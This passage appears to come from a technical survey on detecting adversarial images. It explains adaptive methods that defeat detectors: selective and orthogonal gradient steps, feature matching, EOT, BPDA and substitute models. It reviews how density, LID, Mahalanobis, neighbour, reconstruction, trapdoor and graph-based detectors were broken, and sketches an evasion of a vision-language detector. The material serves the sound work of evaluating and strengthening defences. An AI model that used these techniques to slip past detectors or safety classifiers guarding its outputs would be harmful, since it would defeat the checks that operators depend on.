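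Two terms in an attacker's objective can also conflict. One speech-recognition defence transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares it with the start of the full transcript. If the attacker pushes the short transcript towards the current full transcript, the target keeps changing during the attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead pushed both transcripts towards the final target phrase. Their attack always succeeded, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

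### Working on one requirement at a time

Another remedy is to run two searches in sequence instead of adding the terms together. Against a density test, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, then started a second search from it to make it less likely to be flagged. Each search could then have its own constant.

Bryniarski and colleagues describe a fault they call perturbation waste, in which an attack keeps improving one requirement after meeting it, while the other remains unmet. For example, the search may use up part of its budget pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still labels the image "horse".

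Their first method, selective gradient descent, works on one requirement at a time. Each step lowers the classifier's loss if the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, and lowers the detector's score if it does. The method never adds the two gradients, so their relative size no longer matters and there is no $\lambda$ to tune.

Selective steps can still undo each other when the two gradients point in opposite directions. The second method, orthogonal projected gradient descent, removes the part of each step that would disturb the other requirement. If $a$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss and $b$ the gradient of the detector's score, the classifier step uses

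$$a - \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\, b$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels and an untargeted attack tries to raise the classifier's loss. Let $a = (3, 4)$ be the gradient of the loss and $b = (1, 0)$ the gradient of the detector's score. A step of $0.01a$ changes the pixels by (0.03, 0.04). To first order, this raises the loss by 0.25 and the detector's score by 0.03. Since $a \cdot b = 3$ and $b \cdot b = 1$, the part of $a$ that lies along $b$ is (3, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 4). The step is then (0, 0.04), which raises the loss by 0.16 and leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order, because $(0, 4) \cdot (1, 0) = 0$.

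Once the classifier is wrong, the roles swap. Removing from $b$ the part that lies along $a$ gives $(1, 0) - \tfrac{3}{25}(3, 4) = (0.64, -0.48)$. Moving against this direction lowers the detector's score without changing the classifier's loss, again to first order. Larger steps disturb the other requirement a little because both functions curve. L-infinity attacks often take signs after the projection, which changes $(0.64, -0.48)$ to $(1, -1)$, a direction no longer perpendicular to $a$.

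The paper's description in words is a better guide to implementing the method than its printed formula. Read in the usual notation, the formula projects the wrong way round and gives a step parallel to the classifier's own gradient. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), on training detectors to resist attack, prints the same formula.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table shows the share of targeted attacks that succeeded with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, when each detector rejects 5% of clean images. The first column of figures comes from the detectors' original evaluations.

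| Detector | First reported | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors planted in the classifier (CIFAR-10) | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Second network reading the classifier's dense layers (CIFAR-10) | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Comparison with a wavelet-based second classifier (CIFAR-10) | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels (ImageNet) | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

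With a perturbation budget of 0.031, close to the usual 8/255, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Even with a threshold so strict that the detector rejected half of all clean images, between 62% and 98% of attacks succeeded.

Neither method was always better. On the dense-layer detector at the smaller budget, selective steps did more than twice as well as orthogonal ones, and Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying either blindly. The results also don't show how much the new steps contributed, because the researchers compared them with the detector designers' own attacks and not with a well-tuned joint objective. In the pixel-statistics case, they rebuilt the detector with a small neural network in place of the original set of classifiers, so that result applies mainly to the statistics the detector uses. The techniques are still in use. *GeoDetect* (2026),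 which proposes a detector for models that handle both images and text, includes selective gradient descent among its tests.

### Copying a clean image's features

Feature matching does without the detector's score altogether. The attacker picks a clean image $x_t$ from another class and alters $x$ until the network's internal representation of it, $\Phi(x')$, resembles that of $x_t$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2$$

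If an adversarial image's features exactly matched those of a clean target image, everything computed from those features would also match, including the label and any detection score. The attacker only needs a target that the detector accepts, and a usable detector accepts most clean images. They don't need to know the score's formula or threshold.

Tramèr and colleagues used this on a generative classifier from 2019, a type of model that scores how well each class would account for the image. For every class, it samples ten random codes, tries to reconstruct the image and the label from each, and combines four scores into a logit. A detector then compares the resulting class probabilities with the average for training images of the same class, and rejects the input if they differ too much. Ordinary attacks had done poorly against this system, failing to bring its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to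 zero even with an L-infinity budget of 25/255.

Tramèr and colleagues first compared the four scores and found that only the one for label reconstruction varied much between classes. Running PGD on that score alone brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although this attack wasn't designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the MNIST examples and 10% of the CIFAR-10 examples. Next they tried a joint attack that minimised the detector's statistic directly, but it was slow and failed.

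Matching the logits that the model decoded for a clean image of another class worked much better, and 99% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 fooled both the classifier and the detector. The CIFAR-10 version of the model works on features from an inner layer of a separate, pretrained network rather than on pixels, so an even simpler attack was to match those features. This succeeded 100% of the time within the 8/255 budget.

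On MNIST, each adversarial example worked about 90% of the time, but the model's random codes also caused it to mislabel clean digits in up to 10% of runs. With the random numbers fixed, a simple attack reached a 100% success rate. The attack raised the label-reconstruction loss and stopped as soon as the image also passed the detector.

Feature matching works only if the attacker can reach the target's features within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work that found this hard on adversarially trained networks, and they expected logit matching to do poorly against a detector built on such a network. Matching features at an inner layer also doesn't help the attacker evade a detector that examines something else, such as the raw pixels.

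### Random steps and missing gradients

Some defences change the image or the network at random on every run. The gradient from one run then describes a version of the system that the attacker will never meet again. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to average the gradient over many runs:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L(x; r)] \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x; r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x L(x; r_n)}{n}$$

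Here $L(x; r)$ is the attacker's loss when the defence makes the random choices $r$, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the choices from $n$ separate runs. If the runs are independent, averaging the gradients from 40 of them cuts the random error by a factor of about six and leaves the direction that works for most runs.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked a defence that resizes each image by a random amount and pads it at a random position. Its designers had tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of these changes, and accuracy fell to 32.8%. They had called an attack that used many more changes "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled new changes as their attack ran and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

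An attacker facing a random defence has to average gradients at every step of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues criticise an evaluation that instead ran several attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, since an average of failed attacks is unlikely to succeed. The attacker also needs a suitable objective. Against one noise test, PGD with averaged gradients had little success until they combined the averaging with logit matching.

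Other defences include a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image. A pixel at 0.62 becomes 0.6, and so does one at 0.63, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real rounding step to compute the output, then pretends when computing the gradient that the step had returned its input unchanged. In symbols, for a classifier $f$ and a preparatory step $g$ with $g(x) \approx x$,

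$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

The attack now gets a direction for each pixel, and after enough small moves a pixel passes 0.65 and rounds to 0.7. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually takes more iterations. If a processing step changes its input too much for this substitution, the attacker can use another smooth function that approximates the step. Athalye and colleagues found that the approximation should replace the real step only in the gradient calculation. When they also used it to compute the output, some attacks became much weaker and others became useless.

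Athalye and colleagues tested backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. At a perturbation budget of 0.031, the designers' own attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50%, while BPDA reduced it to 0%. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven depended on obstructing gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and one partly. Most of the nine defences were meant to label attacked images correctly, but a detector with a random or rounded step can be attacked in the same way.

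Attackers often need both BPDA and gradient averaging. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that deletes random pixels and then fills them in. BPDA alone reduced its accuracy to 35%, and averaging 40 gradients at each step reduced it further to 15%. They add that BPDA suits only steps that are already almost smooth. Bryniarski and colleagues had to construct a smooth version of the steganalysis detector's pixel-counting step before they could attack it.

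If no good substitute is available, the attacker can sample points near the image instead. One defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the output jump after tiny changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points to find the overall slope. The attack cut accuracy to 0% for a model claimed to keep 13.1%, and to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one claimed to keep 50%.

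### How much skill the attack takes

Choosing among these techniques takes judgement, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could do the whole job. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how far AI agents could get. They gave agents the description and code of a defence and asked for adversarial examples that beat it. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 tidy versions written as teaching exercises.

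One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The gap suggests that messy code was a large part of the difficulty. These results are for models from early 2025 or earlier, and agents have since become much better at programming, so a defender shouldn't count on attackers lacking the expertise.

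### Attacking without the detector's parameters

An attacker who can't see inside the detector can still attack a substitute. Carlini and Wagner repeated their split-data test on MNIST with the detector that reads the classifier's inner layers, training one detector on each half of the data. The attacker knew the classifier and the first detector, and had to get past the second. Examples that only just fooled the classifier and first detector succeeded 84% of the time. High-confidence examples succeeded 98% of the time, but their mean distortion was 28% larger.

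The extra distortion helps because the two detectors have slightly different boundaries. An image that barely passes the substitute may fail the real detector, while one well inside the substitute's accepted region will probably pass both.

Transfer works less well when the substitute is a poor copy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and that even two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside. This is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's finding, because their attacker knew the detector's design and training method, had data of the same kind, and could accept a larger change to the image. An attacker who had to guess the design and keep changes small would do worse.

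For some detectors, the attacker lacks only the reference data. *GeoDetect* scores an input by its position relative to a batch of clean examples. In one of its tests, the attacker knows everything except that batch and builds a substitute detector using a different one.

### Training a detector on adaptive attacks

Defenders can use the same techniques to generate training examples. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to recover the original labels of images optimised to attack both networks jointly. The system rejects an input when the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. The thresholds reject about 5% of clean images.

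The verifier and four simpler detectors were each attacked directly with PGD at the 8/255 budget. The simpler detectors were based on confidence, a related score called energy, distance from clean data, and inner activations. They accepted between 97% and 100% of the images that fooled the classifier. The verifier accepted 57% on CIFAR-10, 57% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 51% on STL-10, a set of larger pictures. The gain came from the adaptive training. In one CIFAR-10 run, removing that training raised the share the verifier accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%.

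The training images also produced inner activations similar to those of the target class, a form of feature matching. This made the verifier more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but easier to fool. It accepted 57% of the CIFAR-10 attacks, while a version without this matching accepted 51%.

The protection was much weaker against an L2 attack with a limit of 3.0, which the verifier had not seen in training. The verifier accepted about 95% of those images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. Image size probably explains part of the difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, and the L2 attacker could make considerably larger changes than the attacks used in training. For an STL-10 image at its usual size of 96 by 96 pixels, the same calculation gives 5.2, which is more than the L2 attacker was allowed.

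Even the L-infinity figures probably understate the risk from an attacker who would accept any wrong label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far assigned each attack a single target class, but such an attacker could try the other eight wrong classes if the first target failed.

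## Comparing an input with clean data

The designer of a similarity test must decide which numbers to compare between an input and clean images, and how to turn the comparison into a score.

### Why raw pixels mislead

The simplest method is to compare pixels. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel did this with principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least by how much their weights vary across the training images. MNIST images, which are 28 by 28 pixels, have 784 patterns. They found that adversarial images have larger weights on the last patterns than clean images do, and proposed using this difference to detect them.

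Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to how the dataset was made. Its creators placed each digit in the middle of a larger blank grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 patterns consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack changes pixels all over the image, including the border, so it affects those patterns. Carlini and Wagner's attacks evaded detection by leaving those patterns unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

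Kathrin Grosse and colleagues proposed a more general pixel test, which compares whole sets of images using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic for judging whether two samples come from the same distribution. Comparing sets should be easier than judging a single image, but Carlini and Wagner found that the test couldn't distinguish 100 adversarial MNIST digits from clean ones, or even 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones.

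Pixel distance is a poor way to detect adversarial images because they are designed to be very close to clean ones. Two ordinary photographs of horses can differ far more in their pixels than one of them differs from its attacked copy. A detector can instead compare images in the later layers of a classifier, where images of the same class tend to cluster together. If the network labels an attacked horse "truck", the image must have moved towards the trucks in those layers, and the detector can check whether it is close to real truck images there.

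Using internal features does not guarantee success, though. Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied PCA to the outputs of a network's convolutional layers and trained a chain of simple classifiers on the results, one per layer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reported that the first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested the design against their own stronger attack. On MNIST, the first classifier caught 62% of attacks but also flagged 37% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% of attacks and flagged 40% of clean images. The chain rejects an image if any of its classifiers does, so the false alarms added up, and the full chain rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

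### Density estimation

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how densely clean images surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. If the classifier labels $x$ as class $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images of that class, the score is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

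where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in that layer and $\sigma$, the bandwidth, sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. The minus sign makes nearby images count for more than distant ones. The detector rejects an input if its density is below a threshold.

Suppose there are only three training images of trucks and $\sigma$ is 1. An input at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 from them gets contributions of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, which average to a score of 0.39. An input at distances 2, 2.5 and 3 scores about 0.007. The score depends heavily on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is too small, the density is a set of isolated spikes around the training images, and if it is too large, the density hardly varies. In a later comparison, *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that the best bandwidth was 3.79 for its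 MNIST network and 0.26 for its CIFAR-10 network.

Feinman and colleagues recognised that the test would work poorly if an adversarial image landed very close to clean images of the wrong class. They therefore combined density with a second score, based on how much the network's outputs vary under dropout. The combination gave an AUC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN. Density alone also looked promising, since 92.4% of the adversarial images produced by one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 had a lower density than their originals.

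Carlini and Wagner found the reverse on CIFAR-10. Even without an attack designed to evade the detector, 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than their originals, so the detector would have rated them as cleaner.

Differences in the attacks and networks could explain the conflict. Feinman and colleagues used a version of the attack that changes as few pixels as possible, and its changes on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 size of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner looked for the closest adversarial image in L2 distance, and their changes averaged about 0.17 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Feinman and colleagues used a 12-layer network with 82.6% accuracy, while Carlini and Wagner used a ResNet, a more modern design, with 91.5%.

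The detector did work against oblivious attacks on MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner used the two-stage search described earlier to attack it directly on that dataset. They required each adversarial image to have a higher density than half of the training images, which is stricter than most thresholds would be. The mean L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough that people could begin to notice the changes. This was one of the largest increases among the ten detectors they studied.

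Keeping the reference images secret added no further protection. The attack computed density from a random sample of only 100 training images. When the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker had just the other 5%, the attack succeeded with the same distortion.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density can miss differences in how an input's neighbours are arranged. Ma and colleagues gave an example in which a clean point and an adversarial point had the same density, the same number of close neighbours and the same average distance to them. They instead proposed measuring local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

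If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours. If they fill a solid block, it takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore gives the dimension of the space the points fill. Clean images of one class vary in a limited number of ways, so they should lie near something like a sheet within the much larger space of possible images. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push an image off the sheet, where its nearest neighbours are all at roughly the same distance.

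Let $r_1(x), \dots, r_k(x)$ be the distances from an input to its $k$ nearest clean neighbours, in increasing order. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are −1.386, −0.693 and 0. They average −0.693, so the estimate is 1/0.693, or about 1.4. With neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms are −0.105, −0.051 and 0, and the estimate is about 19. The estimate depends only on the ratios between the distances, so neighbours at 10, 20 and 40 would also give 1.4, although the density there would be far lower.

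Ma and colleagues took the clean neighbours from random batches of 100 images, using the nearest 20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the nearest 30 on SVHN. They computed the estimate at every layer, which gave 26 numbers per image for their CIFAR-10 network. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted score, to separate adversarial images from clean and randomly noisy ones. They included the noisy images so that the detector would not treat harmless noise as an attack.

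In the first tests, the detector performed well against the Carlini-Wagner attack, with an AUC of 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN. A CIFAR-10 detector trained only on examples from the one-step fast gradient method still reached 0.933 against Carlini-Wagner.

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added the dimensionality score to the attacker's loss. When the detector used a single layer, the attack failed on every MNIST image, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. It always failed when the detector used all layers.

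Athalye and colleagues explained why the attack's failures were not evidence of a strong detector. The attack could change an image by any amount, so a failure meant that its search had got stuck. The detector's score depends on which clean images are nearest, and these change as the attack alters the image. The score's gradient reflects only the current neighbours, so following it doesn't lead towards an image whose new neighbours give a low score.

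An oblivious attack, which ignores the detector, succeeded where an adaptive attack had failed. It targeted only the classifier and aimed for high confidence in the wrong label. With an L-infinity budget of 0.015, about half the usual 8/255, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images and 98% of the clean ones.

This is probably because a barely successful adversarial image lies near the boundary between two classes, with neighbours from both, while a high-confidence one lies deeper among images of the wrong class. Ma and colleagues had used the attack's default settings and left varying the confidence to future work. They also presented the detector as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a complete defence.

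Two other papers found the same weakness. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied the attacker's confidence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the score was of limited use. It was also ineffective on adversarial examples made for a different network. *ML-LOO* (2019), which proposes a rival detector, reports that dimensionality, density and Mahalanobis distance all did poorly on sets of attacks with mixed confidence, even when the detectors' training data included such attacks.

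### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced individual neighbours with a summary of each class. They computed the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The score is

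$$M(x) = \max_c \, -\left(f(x) - \mu_c\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x) - \mu_c\right)$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector of the input. This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, so a low score is suspicious.

Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature naturally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that differs from the class average by 2 in the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4, or 1. If it differs by 2 in the second feature instead, the squared distance is 4/0.25, or 16.

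The method treats each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points, and gives every cloud the same shape. Lee and colleagues argued that this was reasonable because such a model gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest average, using a distance that accounts for the clouds' shape, was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

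They added two refinements. Before measuring the score, they changed the image slightly in the direction that raised it, which tended to separate clean and abnormal inputs further. They also computed the score at several layers and combined the results with a logistic regression. On the related task of detecting street-number images sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the two refinements together raised the detection rate from 54.5% to 96.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

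Lee and colleagues then compared the method with density and dimensionality on attacked images. The table shows their AUCs and those of Ma and colleagues for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Density, with a second score | Dimensionality | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network (Ma and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.99 | not tested |
| DenseNet (Lee and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
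| ResNet (Lee and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The results in the density column aren't perfectly comparable, because Ma and colleagues combined density with variation under dropout, and Lee and colleagues combined it with the classifier's confidence. Even so, density was little better than guessing on the two more modern networks. This fits Carlini and Wagner's result on a ResNet and suggests that a detector's AUC on one network is a poor guide to its performance on another.

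The Mahalanobis detector's performance also depended on which attacks it was trained on. When Lee and colleagues trained the logistic regression only on the fast gradient sign method, the ResNet detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.94 against the Carlini-Wagner attack and from 0.92 to 0.78 against DeepFool, which searches for the nearest decision boundary.

All of these attacks targeted the classifier alone. The distance to a class average changes smoothly with the features, so an attacker can include it in a joint objective without the difficulty caused by changing neighbours. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked a simplified version of this distance test that ignores correlations between features. It accepted every adversarial image on CIFAR-10, and its AUC was 0.0055, so it almost always scored the attacked images as cleaner than real clean ones.

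This doesn't show how well the full detector would resist attack, because it checks more layers and adjusts the image before scoring it. The adjustment uses the sign of a gradient, so an attacker can't get a useful gradient through it. But it changes the image only slightly, so BPDA, which computes gradients as if such a step did nothing, should still work.

### Nearest neighbours and their labels

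The scores so far use distances. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used the labels of the nearby images. At each layer, their method finds the $k$ training images whose activations are closest to the input's. For each possible label $j$, it counts the neighbours that have a different label and adds the counts across layers:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\text{layers } l} \#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ at layer } l \text{ with a label other than } j\}$$

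It turns this count into a p-value by comparing it with the counts for held-out clean images and their true labels, much like the conformal method described earlier. The system chooses the label with the highest p-value and can reject the input if that p-value, which Papernot and McDaniel call the prediction's credibility, is too low.

Suppose a system checks five neighbours at each of three layers. For an attacked image of a horse, it finds five horses at the first layer, three horses and two trucks at the second, and five trucks at the third. The count against "horse" is 0 + 2 + 5 = 7 and the count against "truck" is 5 + 3 + 0 = 8, so the system prefers "horse". If only 10 of 1,000 held-out clean images have a count of 7 or more, the credibility is 1%, and a detector with a 5% cut-off would reject the image. A clean image of a truck would typically have trucks as neighbours at most layers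 and a much lower count.

This approach is attractive because an attack on the classifier only needs to change the final layer's output, so the neighbours at earlier layers may still show what the image really is. A reviewer can also inspect the neighbours, since they are training images.

The neighbour count has no useful gradient, because a small change to the input usually leaves it unchanged. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner (2019) replaced the count with a smooth approximation, in which a training image's influence fades gradually with distance instead of stopping at the $k$-th neighbour. The attacker can then use gradient descent to move the input closer to training images of a wrong class. This attack did much better against the method than earlier ones. As with dimensionality, the method had seemed stronger than it was partly because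 attackers had found it hard to optimise against.

### Comparing an input with its reconstruction

A designer can also train a network to rebuild clean images and measure how well it rebuilds the input. Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen (2017) did this in *MagNet*. They used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted internal representation. If $A(x)$ is the reconstruction, the basic score is

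$$E(x) = \|x - A(x)\|$$

An autoencoder trained on clean digits should reproduce clean digits well and unusual inputs badly, so a large reconstruction error is suspicious. MagNet also compares the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction. If an input passes the tests, MagNet classifies the reconstruction instead of the original, in the hope that reconstruction has removed any small perturbation.

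Meng and Chen designed MagNet to resist attackers who don't know its parameters, and proposed choosing at random from several autoencoders to make it less predictable. Carlini and Wagner broke it later the same year without knowing its parameters. They trained substitute autoencoders and made adversarial examples against them, which also fooled MagNet with only slightly more distortion.

Reconstruction has a more basic weakness, which Athalye and colleagues demonstrated on a defence called Defense-GAN. This defence uses a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic digit $G(z)$. Before classifying an image, it searches for the $z$ that makes $G(z)$ closest to the image, then classifies $G(z)$ instead. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's own outputs for digits that were close to a clean image but received the wrong label, and found one for every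 clean image they tried. The average distance from the clean image was less than 1.5 times that needed to fool an undefended classifier.

The generator can produce convincing digits that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect search would return such a digit unchanged, so its reconstruction error would be zero and a detector based on that error would accept it.

Defense-GAN's actual, imperfect search often moved these digits to slightly different ones, which made the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real system with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 55%. The remaining accuracy was therefore partly due to the imperfect search. A similar defence, PixelDefend, changes each image into a nearby one to which a model of natural images assigns a higher probability. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% at a budget of 0.031, and BPDA cut this to 9%.

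Samar Fares and colleagues (2024) adapted reconstruction to vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them in words. Their detector, *MirrorCheck*, asks the model to caption the input, gives the caption to an image generator, and compares the generated picture with the original. If $T$ is the captioning model, $G$ the image generator and $E$ an image encoder that turns a picture into a feature vector, the score is the similarity

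$$\mathrm{sim}\left(E(x),\; E(G(T(x)))\right)$$

If an attack has made the model describe a photograph of a horse as "a red truck", the generator will draw a truck, and the feature vectors of the photograph and the drawing should differ. The comparison has to use features because two pictures that fit the same caption can have very different pixels.

An attacker might evade MirrorCheck without gradients through the image generator. They could choose a false caption, generate a picture from it once, and then use feature matching to alter the input so that the model gives that caption and the encoder's features for the input resemble those for the picture. This would be harder if the attacker didn't know which encoder the detector used, although changes made using a similar encoder might still work. A convincing test of MirrorCheck should include this attack.

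### Planted signatures

A trapdoor detector measures how similar an input is to a known attack pattern, instead of how far it is from clean data. Shawn Shan, Emily Wenger and colleagues introduced the idea in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020). While training the classifier, the defender adds a small pattern to some images and labels them all as, say, "truck". The network learns to associate the pattern with "truck", whatever else is in the image. An attacker who follows the gradient towards "truck" is likely to find this shortcut, because it is an easy way to change the label.

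The defender records the average internal activations that the pattern produces. This average is the trapdoor's signature, $S_t$ for class $t$. For each new input, the detector computes the cosine similarity

$$\cos\left(g(x), S_t\right) = \frac{g(x) \cdot S_t}{\|g(x)\| \, \|S_t\|}$$

where $g(x)$ is the input's activations at the same layer, and rejects the input if the similarity is too high. The method depends on attackers taking the shortcut. Other adversarial examples still exist, and one that reaches "truck" by a different route needn't resemble the signature.

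Nicholas Carlini (2020) found such examples in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. He reduced the basic version's true-positive rate to 0% and its AUC to 0.02 within the original distortion limits. He called the break partial because Shan and colleagues had since amended the defence to resist his attack. The following year, the orthogonal attack described earlier also defeated trapdoors.

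### Newer detectors that compare internal activity

Several detectors from 2026 use patterns of activity across a whole network instead of distances at separate layers. Their published results look much better than those of the older methods, but the attacks used to test them vary greatly in strength.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records a classifier's internal activity as a graph while it processes an input. The nodes are neurons or groups of neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold, and an edge links two nodes when one feeds into the other. A CIFAR-10 image produces a graph with about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 edges. A second network learns to distinguish the graphs of clean images from those of adversarial images.

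When trained and tested on the same CIFAR-10 attack, the detector caught between 89% and 99% of adversarial examples at a 1% false-positive rate. It also did well when trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, or the reverse. But as the paper acknowledges, none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, so the results apply only to oblivious attackers, against whom many broken detectors had also done well.

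The test was also fairly easy. The perturbation budget went up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255, and larger changes may leave clearer traces. The test used only 200 clean images for each attack, so a 1% false-positive rate means two false alarms. The percentages in the tests across attack types are consistent with a sample of only 30 clean and 30 adversarial images. If so, even a result with no false alarms would only show that the false-positive rate is below about 10%.

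Speed is another obstacle. The paper estimates that extracting a CIFAR-10 graph takes 15 to 25 milliseconds, but its table of measurements gives 16 to 21 seconds. The paper concludes that the current version suits offline investigation better than checking inputs as they arrive.

All detectors that use a classifier's internal features stop working when the classifier changes, because two networks can learn the same task but represent it in incompatible ways. Vashagh and Razavi-Far address this problem in *GraphRectify*. When they moved a trained detector to a new classifier without adapting it, its average AUC was 0.30, worse than random guessing. Their method summarises activity at four stages of the classifier, links stages with similar activity in a small graph, and trains a network to detect adversarial inputs from the graph. After a change of classifier, it keeps that network and learns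 corrections that make the new features resemble the old ones.

With adaptation, the average AUC rose to 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. But when only 1% of the new training data was available, the detector trained from scratch scored higher, with 0.789 compared with 0.764 for the adapted one.

This evaluation is a better test than NeuroTrace's because all four attacks targeted the classifier and detector together. But the attacks may have been weak. The one-step attack lowered the AUC to 0.836, while an attack with 100 steps left it at 0.912. A longer search should normally do at least as well as a single step, so the 100-step attack probably failed to optimise against the detector properly.

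One possible cause is the perturbation waste described earlier, because the joint objective gives the classifier and detector losses equal, fixed weights. Repeating the attack with selective or orthogonal steps would test this. The evaluation also used only L-infinity attacks and did not report a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their other detector, the separately trained verifier described earlier, more carefully. They kept only adversarial images that made the classifier give the chosen label, and checked that each one stayed within the perturbation limit. Three L-infinity attacks gave nearly identical results, although the verifier was trained on only one of them. This agreement makes it less likely that one attack simply failed, but all three could share a weakness because they used the verifier's score in similar ways.

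The "signatures" in this method are different from those planted by trapdoors. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far selected up to 256 activations that best separated real members of the class from adversarial images with the same label. They recorded the usual value of each activation, $\mu_{cj}$, and its usual spread, $\rho_{cj}$. The distance of an image from the signature of class $c$ is

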